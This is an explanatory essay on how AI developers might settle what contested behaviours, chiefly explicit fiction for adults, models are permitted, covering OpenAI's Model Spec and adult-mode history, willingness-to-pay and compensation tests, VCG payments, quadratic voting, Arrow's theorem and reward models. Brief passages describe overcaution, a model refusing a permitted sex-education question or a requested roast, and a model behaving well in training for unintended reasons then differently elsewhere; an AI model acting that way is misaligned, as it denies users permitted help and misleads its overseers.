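# Deciding what AI models may do when people disagree: user preferences or common standards

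## What it means to permit a contested AI behaviour

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, takes requests from hundreds of millions of people, who disagree about what it should agree to do. Some want it to write explicit fiction, argue one side of a political question or play a romantic partner, while others think no such model should. In practice, the companies that train the models decide, and proposals for how they should decide fall into two broad groups. Under the first, companies would add up what people want, measured by what they would pay or by their votes and ratings. Under the second, companies would look for a rule they could justify to everyone, however many people stand on each side.

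An adult might ask a general assistant for a sexually explicit short story about two fictional, consenting adults. The story includes no real people, and the law where the user lives allows people to write and read such stories.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, addresses almost exactly this request in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. (Such a document is called a model specification; Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is another.) The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who wants a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train (OpenAI, 2025). In the approved answer, the model declines to be explicit and then writes a story that is suggestive but not graphic. An explicit story counts as a violation. OpenAI adds that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first version of the document in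 May 2024, and that it was exploring how to offer one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that verified adults would get erotica, and Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president for product policy, spoke out against the plan, according to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. In early March 2026 the company delayed the feature, though a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reaffirmed "the principle of treating adults like adults". Later that month OpenAI put it on hold indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) still found no release date. Some of the resistance was commercial. Thubron links the decision to a turn towards business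 customers and to investors' worry about the scandal over Grok, a rival chatbot, producing images that undressed people. The episode is therefore good evidence that people who knew the product disagreed about the feature, but weaker evidence that they disagreed on moral grounds.

### Permission, default and requirement

A contested behaviour is one that a model could lawfully engage in and that informed people disagree about permitting. The story about two invented adults meets both conditions. A sexual story about a high-school freshman and a teacher does not, and OpenAI has its models refuse to write it. Child abuse material and help with biological weapons are among the red lines the company applies to every deployment of its models. Almost nobody argues for changing these rules, so setting them doesn't require a theory of how to handle disagreement.

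The boundary is unclear in places. What is lawful depends on the country, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) notes that the user and the business deploying the model may be subject to different laws. A small change can also move a request across the boundary. If the user gives one of the characters the name and face of a real person who has not agreed to appear, that person has grounds to complain, whatever the user wants. OpenAI ruled out sexual deepfakes even while it was considering an adult mode.

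A permission is a rule that a model may do something when asked. A default is what the model does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else. A requirement obliges the model to do something whatever that business would prefer. Distinguishing these three changes much of the dispute over explicit fiction. A parent's fear that an assistant will slip erotica into a bedtime story is about a default. A homework service that wants no sexual content on its site has no reason to fear a permission, because it could still switch the behaviour off, but a requirement would take that choice away.

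OpenAI's document has examples of each. Its models avoid gratuitous abuse by default, but they should roast a "short and balding computer science professor" who asks for it. They treat political questions neutrally by default, but will write a speech for one candidate on request. OpenAI's commitment that people who use ChatGPT should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information is close to a requirement.

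OpenAI counts a refusal to roast the professor as a violation, because its models should honour a user's request unless something with higher authority forbids it. Saying that a model "may" do something therefore leaves users and businesses free to choose it, but obliges the model to comply. Another developer could let its model decline some permitted requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends the stricter arrangement, arguing that if the company trained its models to pick which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

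### From a written rule to what a model does

A permission usually starts as a written rule, and the rule's place in the document matters as much as its wording. OpenAI, for example, gives every rule in its Model Spec one of five levels of authority.

| Level | Who can change what the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | No recipe for methamphetamine |
| System | OpenAI alone | No erotica outside scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts |
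| Developer | The business deploying the model, within OpenAI's limits | A tutoring service has the model give hints and hold back the solution |
| User | A user or business, by saying so explicitly | No gratuitous abuse |
| Guideline | A user or business, even by implication | No swearing, until someone asks for a realistic pirate |

The ban on erotica is a system-level rule. OpenAI separated the system level from the root level in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and uses it for rules that may vary with the product or the user's age. OpenAI could therefore lift the ban only for adults, while users and outside businesses could not lift it at all. Such a permission would depend on how accurately OpenAI can identify adults. The company began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, and Tom's Guide reports complaints from adults whom the system had classified as teenagers.

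The rule's wording also requires someone to judge where erotica ends and literature with sex in it begins. OpenAI makes an exception for artistic contexts, and a short story appears to be one, yet the explicit version of the train story counts as a violation.

Text alone does not change a model, so developers train it on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, often using a reward model that combines many raters' verdicts into one score. OpenAI published the first draft in 2024 partly as guidance for the researchers and trainers who do this work, and with this method a rule reaches the model through the people who apply it.

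After training come the settings. A business writes standing instructions for its own service, and users add theirs, within whatever the higher levels allow.

OpenAI is fairly candid about how training falls short of the Model Spec. Training lags behind changes to the text, sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation that real users produce. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model might learn to avoid explicit stories by avoiding the subject of sex, and would then refuse a plain biological question about intercourse that it should answer under the Model Spec.

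*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models comply with its Model Spec, using 596 short test conversations that cover 225 of the document's clauses. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Two later models did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.3 Instant at 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%.

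These scores come from a company testing its own models against its own rules with its own grader, although researchers reviewed every prompt by hand and checked the marking guides against human verdicts. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts are everyday requests with no tricks, they are not weighted by importance or frequency, and the older models were graded against a document that had changed since their training. With fewer than three prompts per clause on average, an overall score cannot show how reliably any model follows the rule on erotica. It also measures only how closely a model follows the text, so a model could score perfectly even if the rules were bad.

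The figures date from March 2026, and both the models and the Model Spec have changed since. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, and it introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in July. On 29 October it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, listed in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

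In one of the October changes, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style because it held that style should follow each user's preferences, but it kept the rule that models answer questions objectively. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses the user would like to hear it. The same document therefore leaves some matters to user preference and applies a common rule to others unless the user explicitly asks for an exception.

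### Three meanings of "objective"

OpenAI asks its models to be objective, meaning that they should give even-handed answers. This is different from having an objective standard for deciding what a model may do. People use the phrase "objective standard" in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Sometimes they mean a moral truth. On this reading, there is a fact about whether it is wrong for a machine to write the train story, even if everybody is mistaken about it. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that developers don't need to wait for them to settle the question. Even if moral truths exist, a developer can only build in somebody's beliefs about them, and people reasonably hold conflicting beliefs.

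Gabriel argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral outlooks can endorse on reflection. A rule is then "objective" in a second sense if one could justify it to everyone it binds. Such a rule can exist whether or not there are moral truths. It also need not be popular, because the test is how good the reasons given to each person are, and a majority can have poor reasons for its view.

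Lawyers use the term in a third way. A court hearing a negligence claim compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, and it compares a surgeon with competent surgeons. The standard is objective in that good intentions do not excuse a defendant who fails to meet it. It rests on shared expectations about conduct, which are still forming for AI assistants.

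Rules of the second and third kinds are common standards, because their authority does not depend on how many people want them or how strongly. Someone who believes in moral truth might object that this gives up on finding the right answer too early, because more capable AI could one day help to find it. Gabriel mentions writers who hope for that after a long period of reflection. OpenAI doubts that intelligence alone can determine which trade-offs to make where values conflict. Whoever is right, the model has to respond to the user's request before the question is settled.

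### What people want, and how anyone could tell

Anyone who appeals to preferences has to say which preferences they mean. Suppose a man tells a pollster that AI assistants should refuse to write erotica, and a week later asks one to write some. His answer to the pollster is a stated preference. His request is evidence of a revealed preference, which an observer infers from behaviour. His informed preference is what he would want if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. Some of those facts are still unknown. Android Authority reports that OpenAI wants research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides about an adult mode.

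He may not be inconsistent, because the poll was about what assistants should do for everybody and his request was about his own evening. A preference about what other people do or get is called an external preference. Whether such preferences should count at all is a separate and hard question.

Gabriel explains why behaviour can be a misleading guide, even though companies are tempted to rely on it because they have so much of it on record. Many different aims can lead to the same choice. The man may like erotica, be curious, or be testing the limits. People also choose things that harm them, through addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. And behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face. A company that refuses every explicit request will learn little from its logs about how users would act if such requests were allowed, or whether they would be glad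 of the permission a year later.

Informed preferences avoid some of these errors, but nobody can observe them. Someone has to infer them by correcting the preferences people show, and that correction depends on the corrector's own idea of good reasoning. Gabriel adds, following Hume, that a fully informed and consistent person can still want to harm himself or others. A developer who relies on informed preferences may therefore still need some limit that does not come from preferences.

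### Refusing is also a policy

A developer who tries to avoid a difficult dispute by having the model refuse still takes a side, because the model must respond somehow and a refusal is the response some people wanted. It also applies their preference to every user. The non-graphic story that OpenAI prefers is a compromise, and it too suits some people better than others.

A company that delegates the decision is still taking a position on who should decide and how. OpenAI, for example, gives businesses broad latitude, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. It objects to leaving the matter to the model's judgement because people would lose the means of debating where the limits should lie. Joanne Jang, who works on model behaviour at OpenAI, has said that no single set of standards will please the whole world, The Decoder reports. Separate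 settings for separate users would ease much of the conflict, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that no assistant should write such a story for anyone. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats the general problem as one of governance, which means asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this.

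The main accounts differ on how the developer should reason about the train story. Under a willingness-to-pay rule, the model writes it if the people who want it would pay more to have it than the objectors would pay to prevent it. Under a voting or rating rule, the developer collects many people's judgements and combines them by a fixed method. Public reason restricts the developer to grounds that reasonable people could accept whatever their religion or view of sex. A Kantian looks for a principle that everyone could will. Under T. M. Scanlon's related theory, the principle must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. On the reasonable-person standard, the model should do what a sensible and decent person would do in an assistant's job.

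## Letting willingness to pay decide

A vote shows which side each person is on, but not how much they care. Suppose three people share an assistant and must decide whether it may write explicit fiction. Ana would pay up to 30 dollars to allow it. Ben would pay 12 dollars to prevent it, and Cal would pay 10. If they vote, the fiction loses two to one. But allowing it is worth 30 dollars to Ana, which is 8 more than the 22 dollars Ben and Cal would pay in total to prevent it.

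One argument against the majority's vote for refusal is that all three people could be better off if the assistant helped Ana and she compensated the other two. If Ana gave Ben 13 dollars and Cal 11, she would keep 6 dollars' worth of benefit, and Ben and Cal would each be a dollar better off than if the assistant had refused. Ben and Cal could not pay Ana enough to accept a refusal, because they would pay at most 22 dollars between them to stop something worth 30 to her.

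In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Such changes are rare where people disagree, and in 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. The permission therefore passes even if Ana keeps her 30 dollars and Ben and Cal get nothing.

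Ben and Cal have little to complain about if Ana pays them, but if she doesn't, they have lost, and it doesn't help them much that she could have paid. A company with hundreds of millions of users would struggle to find and pay everyone who objects to a given permission, so anyone who wants it to use this test has to explain why the people who lose out without compensation should accept the result.

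### Hanson's case for giving people what they want

In *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson imagines a neutral adviser to people in conflict. The adviser estimates what a proposed deal is worth in dollars to each person and recommends it if the total is positive. If cash payments are easy to arrange, the adviser builds them into the deal. If not, the adviser recommends following the same rule across many disputes, so that each person's gains on some topics outweigh their losses on others. Hanson thinks a person could expect to lose overall only if they had private information that the adviser was underestimating their losses on topic after topic.

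Bryan Caplan, a colleague who debated Hanson that week, thought that many more people would lose. He wrote on Econlib (2009) that human preferences vary enormously, and that an elderly, childless misanthrope may not live long enough to see the long-run benefits. He guessed that at least 10% of people would end up worse off. Hanson replied in the comments that the relevant number was how many people could expect to lose if they had to decide at age ten, which he put at under 1%, given compensation for a few obvious factors. Neither had data to support his estimate. For AI models, there is some reason to side with Caplan, because a person's losses may not be independent of each other. Someone whose religion condemns explicit fiction may well object to romantic role-play and crude jokes too, and would then lose several times for the same reason.

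Hanson also has an answer for people who think a developer should do what is right instead of what people want. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he observes that people consult lawyers, doctors and financial planners to get what they want, and preachers to learn what they should do. They want to be moral, but they often trade morality away for other things they want. On Hanson's account, economists who recommend a modest carbon tax instead of drastic cuts in emissions give morality the weight that people really give it, which is less than people like to pretend. By the same reasoning, a developer that forbids explicit fiction on principle may be giving a moral view more weight than its users do.

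Moral disapproval still counts as one of the things people want. In *Efficient Isn't Moral*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counts even the wants of racists, and relies on other people's offence to outweigh them. Ben's 12 dollars therefore count even if he never sees Ana's story, though people dispute whether a wish to stop other people's conduct should count at all. A reader commented under the post that people usually care far more about what they do at home than others care about stopping them. If so, counting the objectors would rarely change the result. But this is a guess, and it could be wrong where a few keen users face millions of mildly offended people.

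Hanson calls his position dealism. On this view, people in conflict want deals that benefit them, so they have reason to want advisers who can find such deals. He explains in *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* that dealism makes no moral claim, unlike preference utilitarianism, which holds that giving people more of what they want is morally right.

This spares Hanson many philosophical objections, but it makes his argument harder to apply to an AI company. A client can ignore an adviser, but OpenAI, which Ben never hired, decides whether its models will write erotica. If that decision leaves him 12 dollars worse off and he gets nothing in return, OpenAI hasn't offered him a deal. The company would have to tell him why his loss is fair, which is the kind of moral claim Hanson declines to make. Caplan made a related complaint on Econlib (2010) that efficiency helps people who want the efficient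 outcome and hurts people who don't. Hanson then softened his wording to say that efficient deals "tend to" get everyone more of what they want.

Hanson qualifies his argument in two ways. He thinks economists' estimates deserve the least trust on politically charged topics, because influential economists share political sympathies. Many contested behaviours are politically charged. He also recognises that following advice can change what people want. A later post on Overcoming Bias leaves it to the client to decide whether to accept such changes. Clients who choose advisers by past results will reward advice that left them pleased, even if it changed their wants, while those who choose by expected results will avoid changes they fear. An AI romantic partner could change its user's wants in this way. A user might pay little for it in January and a great deal by June, and a developer setting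 one rule for everybody would still have to choose which price to count.

### Bargaining and the cost of being honest

If Ana, Ben and Cal can pay each other, perhaps nobody else needs to do the sum for them. Ronald Coase, another economist, argued in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the same efficient outcome whoever holds the legal right. If Ben and Cal can veto the fiction, Ana will buy their consent for between 22 and 30 dollars. If Ana has a right to the fiction, they would have to pay her at least 30 dollars to give it up, which they won't do. The assistant writes the story either way, and the right affects only whether Ana has to pay Ben and Cal.

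Coase stressed that bargaining is costly in practice, and the costs would be enormous among the users of a general assistant, who would first have to find each other. If each objector had a veto, any of them could hold out for most of Ana's 30 dollars. If Ana had the right instead, each objector would hope that the others would pay to stop her.

AI agents might make some of this bargaining easier. An agent that knew roughly what its user would pay could make thousands of small deals that no human would find worth the time. In April 2023 Hanson added a note to his Overcoming Bias post on dealism, suggesting that people might appoint agents to make deals for them and later keep or replace those agents based on the results. Respondents to a poll he cites preferred this by two to one over having agents draft deals for people to approve. But faster negotiation would not stop people from holding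 out, and a faithful agent would have as much reason to bluff as its user does.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism removes an individual's reason to misstate their preferences. Each person reports what every option is worth to them, and an organiser picks the option with the highest total. Each person then pays for the loss that their taking part causes the others, which is the total value the others would have got from the option best for them as a group, minus the total they get from the option chosen.

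| | Value of permission | Total for the other two if the fiction is permitted | Total for the other two under their own best option | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +30 | −22 | 0 (refuse) | 22 |
| Ben | −12 | +20 | +20 (permit) | 0 |
| Cal | −10 | +18 | +18 (permit) | 0 |

Ana pays 22 dollars because without her the assistant would have refused, sparing Ben and Cal a combined loss of 22. Ben and Cal pay nothing because neither of them changed the result. Ana can't lower her bill by understating her interest. If she claims the fiction is worth only 21 dollars to her, the assistant refuses and she loses something worth 30 that she could have had for 22. Ben can't gain by exaggerating his loss. If he claims a loss of 21 dollars, he blocks the fiction but owes 20 dollars, the net benefit Ana and Cal would have had from it, for a refusal worth only 12 to him.

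The mechanism fails if Ben and Cal collude. If each claims a loss of 31 dollars, the assistant refuses, and neither has to pay because the other's claim alone would have been enough. The mechanism also doesn't compensate anyone. Ana's 22 dollars can't go to Ben and Cal, because they would then have a reason to inflate their losses. If everyone reports honestly, Ben and Cal therefore end up 12 and 10 dollars worse off. If the developer kept the money, it would earn most from the questions on which its users were closely divided.

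Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, adapt this idea to the people who rate a model's answers. Each rater divides a probability between two answers, such as 0.6 and 0.4, instead of choosing the better one, and a formula pools the opinions. In one example, the formula takes the lowest figure that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to one. Raters who know this can exploit it. Suppose one rater prefers the first answer by 0.6 to 0.4, and all the others prefer the second by 0.8 to 0.2. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets a third and the second gets two thirds. If the lone rater instead claims about 0.87 for the first answer, the pooled opinion becomes 0.6 to 0.4, which matches that rater's true preference.

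As a remedy, Park and colleagues propose charging each rater according to how far that rater pulls the pooled result away from the one that would suit the others best. They prove that each rater then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and that the pooled opinion is the one with the smallest total distance from what the raters really think. They suggest that a government agency could collect the payments as a tax, or that an AI company could adjust what it pays its raters.

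This is an early theoretical proposal. Park and colleagues ran experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, but these tested ways of learning and combining raters' preferences, not the payments. The proposal also uses money for a narrower purpose than Hanson does. It measures every rater's distance from the pooled opinion on the same scale, so two raters who report the same probabilities have equal influence, even if one cares intensely and the other barely cares. The payments would keep Ana honest about which answer she prefers, but they wouldn't show that the choice matters more to her than to Ben.

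### Who starts with the right

The example has so far used one figure, 12 dollars, for what the refusal is worth to Ben, but there are two ways to measure it. His willingness to pay is the most he would give up to get the refusal, and his willingness to accept is the least he would take to put up with losing it. The second is usually higher, often by a lot. Ben's income limits what he can pay but not what he can demand. People also tend to mind losing what they have more than they value gaining it, and the gap widens when money can't buy a good substitute.

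Suppose Ben would pay 12 dollars for a refusal but would want 25 to give one up, and Cal would pay 10 but want 20. If the assistant currently refuses, Ana has to buy the permission, and the refusal stands because her 30 dollars are less than the 45 that Ben and Cal want. If the assistant currently writes the fiction, Ben and Cal have to buy the refusal, and the permission stands because their 22 dollars are less than the 30 or more that Ana would want. The outcome therefore depends on who holds the right, contrary to Coase's conclusion, even though bargaining costs nothing.

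Hanson's definition of value has this problem. He measures what a deal is worth to each person by the compensation that would leave them indifferent between the deal and the status quo, so winners count at what they would pay and losers at what they would accept. OpenAI's models currently refuse to write erotica, so a calculation made today would count objectors at what they would accept to allow it, which is the higher figure. Had the company launched its adult mode on schedule, they would count at the lower figure, what they would pay to stop it. The rule about what a model may do could then depend on a product delay, which is a poor reason for it. Tibor Scitovsky found a related fault in the Kaldor–Hicks test: a change can pass the test, and once it has been made, reversing it can pass too.

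The outcome also depends on how the right is protected. Friedman (2013), in *Response to Bork and Landsburg*, explains the legal distinction between property rules and liability rules. Under a property rule, nobody may use another person's property without permission. Under a liability rule, people may do things that harm others but must pay damages. If a property rule protected Ben and Cal, Ana would have to pay whatever price they named to get her fiction. Under a liability rule, she could have it and pay damages set by someone else. The 22 dollars she owes under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism resemble such damages, except that Ben and Cal don't receive them.

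The starting point also explains the best-known objections to willingness to pay. In his opening statement for the debate with Hanson, *The Common Sense Case for Liberty*, Caplan imagined six trillion Nazis who would each pay a dollar for the Holocaust and six million Jews who would each pay 100,000 dollars to prevent it. The Nazis' total is 5.4 trillion dollars higher. In his other example, a millionaire cannibal wants to buy 10,000 orphans from a slave trader, and the orphans have no money to bid against him. Caplan says Hanson accepts such conclusions.

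In both cases the victims have to buy their own lives. If the organiser asked instead what they would accept in exchange for being killed, most would refuse any sum, so killing them could never produce a net benefit. A defender of willingness to pay can answer these examples by assuming that people own their lives. (T. M. Scanlon's theory blocks the first example differently, by forbidding anyone to add up small benefits to many people against a grave harm to one.) But this ownership is a moral right that does not come from anybody's willingness to pay. The dispute about explicit fiction needs a similar but much less obvious assumption about whether Ana starts with a right to the story or Ben and Cal start with a right to an assistant that won't write it.

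### Rich users and poor users

Thirty dollars may mean little to Ana and 12 a good deal to Ben. One correction is to weight each person's dollars by how much a dollar matters to them. If utility is logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so it matters four times as much to someone with a quarter of the income. If Ben and Cal each have a quarter of Ana's income, Ben's 12 dollars count as 48 and Cal's 10 as 40. The weighted sum is then 30 − 48 − 40 = −58, so the assistant refuses. A smaller income gap would also reverse the verdict, as long as Ben's and Cal's incomes are below about 73% of Ana's.

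Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that leaving out the weights does not make the sum neutral, because the result can depend on which good is used as the unit of measurement. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal state what they would give up in time instead of money. If an hour is worth 60 dollars to Ana and 15 to each of the others, she would give up 30 minutes for the fiction, while Ben would give up 48 minutes to prevent it and Cal 40. The permission wins by 8 dollars when the sum is in money but loses by 58 minutes when it is in time, though nobody's preferences have changed.

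Weights matter only if the compensation isn't actually paid. If Ana pays Ben 13 dollars and Cal 11, all three are better off with the permission, and no sensible set of weights would reverse that. In Peitler and Schlag's example of unpaid compensation, a monopolist charges students 20 dollars and adults 35. If a law makes it charge everyone 30, the adults gain 18,750 dollars in total and the students lose 7,500 of the 10,000 they had gained from trading. The adults could compensate the students, but normally they won't. So Peitler and Schlag would rescale each person's utility, with the worst possible outcome as 0 and the best as 1. On that scale the students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33, so the old prices were better if the groups are the same size.

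The result depends heavily on which outcomes the scale includes. If the only two are that the assistant writes the fiction and that it refuses, then Ana's gain and Ben's and Cal's losses each count as 1. This is a majority vote, which ignores how much each person cares. The scale can reflect how much they care only if it includes a wider range of outcomes, so that the fiction can be a large part of what Ana might gain or lose and a small part of what Ben might.

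Another approach is to give everybody the same budget of credits to spend on many questions. The best-known version is quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop. A person can buy several votes on one question, but the cost is the square of the number of votes, so 1 vote costs 1 credit, 3 cost 9 and 9 cost 81. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, a person who cares twice as much as another should buy about twice as many votes. If every vote cost the same, people would tend to spend all their credits on the question they cared about most.

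With 100 credits each, Ana might spend 81 on the fiction, Ben 16 and Cal 9. She would win by 9 votes to 7, much as she did with dollars but without any advantage from her income. If the same ballot includes a question about political neutrality and she spends 64 credits on that, her remaining 36 buy only 6 votes and the fiction loses. Credits measure how much a question matters to a person compared with the other questions on the ballot, so whoever writes the ballot has some power over the result. Fake accounts are another danger for an online service, because someone who spread 81 credits over nine accounts could buy 27 votes instead of 9. Because credits are worthless outside the ballot, a win in credits doesn't show that the winners could have compensated the losers, which was the best argument for using money.

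### What people say AI is worth to them

Most people pay little or nothing for AI models, so their spending is a poor guide to how much they value them. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in the United States in July 2025 and March 2026, with 1,491 and 1,908 usable responses. They asked each respondent whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a single amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, the researchers estimated how willingness to accept varied among users. They measured willingness to accept rather than willingness to pay because respondents already had access to the tools.

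| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Estimated users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Estimated total per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The 2025 median is less certain than the table suggests, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues give it as 2.27 dollars elsewhere in the same paper. But in both years the mean was more than ten times the median. Half of the users in 2026 would have given up every chatbot for a month for about 11 dollars, while 12% turned down even 500 dollars. Adding up dollars gives that minority most of the influence, whereas in a vote they would be 12% of the electorate. Whether this is a merit or a defect of willingness to pay depends on whether one thinks strong feeling deserves extra weight.

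The surveys also offer weak evidence about wealth bias. Respondents with higher incomes gave only slightly higher valuations, and frequency of use was the strongest predictor. That is mildly reassuring, but asking what people would accept is less likely to reveal wealth bias than asking what they would pay, because a poor respondent can demand as much as a rich one.

No money changed hands, and people often name larger sums in hypothetical surveys than in real transactions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a bias present in both surveys should affect the growth in these sums from one survey to the next less than the sums themselves. A stronger remedy is to carry out some of the offers, so that respondents who accept actually lose access and get paid. In a dispute like Ana's, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments would serve the same purpose.

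Protest answers are harder to deal with. Some people refuse to put a price on something because they think it shouldn't be for sale. Ben might say that no sum would get him to accept the assistant writing erotica, but that he would pay nothing to prevent it because he thinks decency should be free. Researchers who discard such answers lose the people with the firmest principles, but taking Ben's refusal of any sum literally would let one person veto everything. The Stanford team limits the problem by capping each person's valuation at 500 dollars, but answers to a yes-or-no question don't show whether a respondent depends on AI for work or finds the offer insulting. Voting credits might provoke fewer protests, since Ben could oppose the erotica without putting a price on his principles.

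The larger difficulty in using these figures to decide what a model may do is that they cover all AI tools at once. They don't give separate prices for explicit fiction, a romantic partner or a model that refuses less often. Nobody can work those out from the total, because a user who would want 200 dollars to give up chatbots might not care whether they write erotica. The surveys also record only what users would lose and, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues say, leave out costs to other people. A researcher could adapt the design by offering Ana money to switch to a version that refuses explicit requests, and offering Ben money to accept that other adults can use a version that doesn't. Ben's half would be much harder to run, because Ana can give up a feature for a month and find out whether she misses it, while Ben would have to put a price on stories he will never see.

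## Combining votes, rankings and ratings

Ben may struggle to put a price on stories he will never see, but he can easily say whether he would prefer the assistant to write them, tone them down or refuse. A method that uses only rankings gives him the same weight as anyone else, whatever he earns. It also needs no units, so the result can't depend on whether people answer in hours or dollars.

With only two options, equal counting leads to majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters and both options alike and always lets one changed vote break a tie. Majority rule has the drawback Ana ran into when Ben and Cal outvoted her.

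*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) adds two practical reasons to consult many people. A diverse group is less likely to overlook something important, and people are more likely to accept a system they helped to shape. But both reasons depend on who takes part. Developers have often recruited raters through crowdwork sites and contractors such as Mechanical Turk and Scale AI, so giving every rater equal weight doesn't give every user equal weight. (OpenAI has also consulted members of the public in separate studies.) Raters also follow instructions, so if a developer tells them to mark down explicit stories, their ratings reflect the developer's rule more than their own views.

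### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Majority rule can break down once there are three options. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Of 23 voters, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Whichever option wins, most voters prefer another one. Three well-known methods each pick a different winner. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, and A wins. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.

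In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that better design can't remove this kind of difficulty. He looked for a method that turns individual rankings into a complete group ranking without cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists the four conditions he imposed:

- Unrestricted domain: the method can handle any coherent rankings that people might have.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
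- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

With three or more options, no method meets all four. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes must weaken independence, which lets views about C affect how the group orders A and B. In lecture slides hosted by ICMS, a mathematics institute in Edinburgh, the economist Eric Maskin argues that independence is unjustifiably strong. If one modifies it and adds May's conditions and a weak consistency condition, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies them all.

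There are other ways to avoid Arrow's result. The theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone, so it doesn't apply to methods that also compare how strongly people feel, as willingness to pay tries to do. Majority rule also works with three or more options if everyone places the options on the same line from strict to permissive, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Majorities then can't form a cycle. Views on explicit fiction may roughly fit this pattern, but not those of a user who wants an explicit story and prefers a refusal to a coy one.

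### Why a reward model is a voting rule

A developer that trains a model on human comparisons may not think of itself as holding an election. It collects many raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt, then looks for the scores that best predict those choices, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) is the score of answer a, then

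P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. To find the scores, the developer minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

L(r) = − Σ p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers, and p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. The loss is high when the scores give a low probability to a choice that many raters made.

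The formula assumes that each answer has one true score and that raters who disagree have made random errors. This is reasonable if they are checking arithmetic. If they disagree about erotica, there may be no true score, and the fitted score is a compromise between the two sides. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the rater's identity as hidden context, meaning that it affects the choice but the reward model never receives it.

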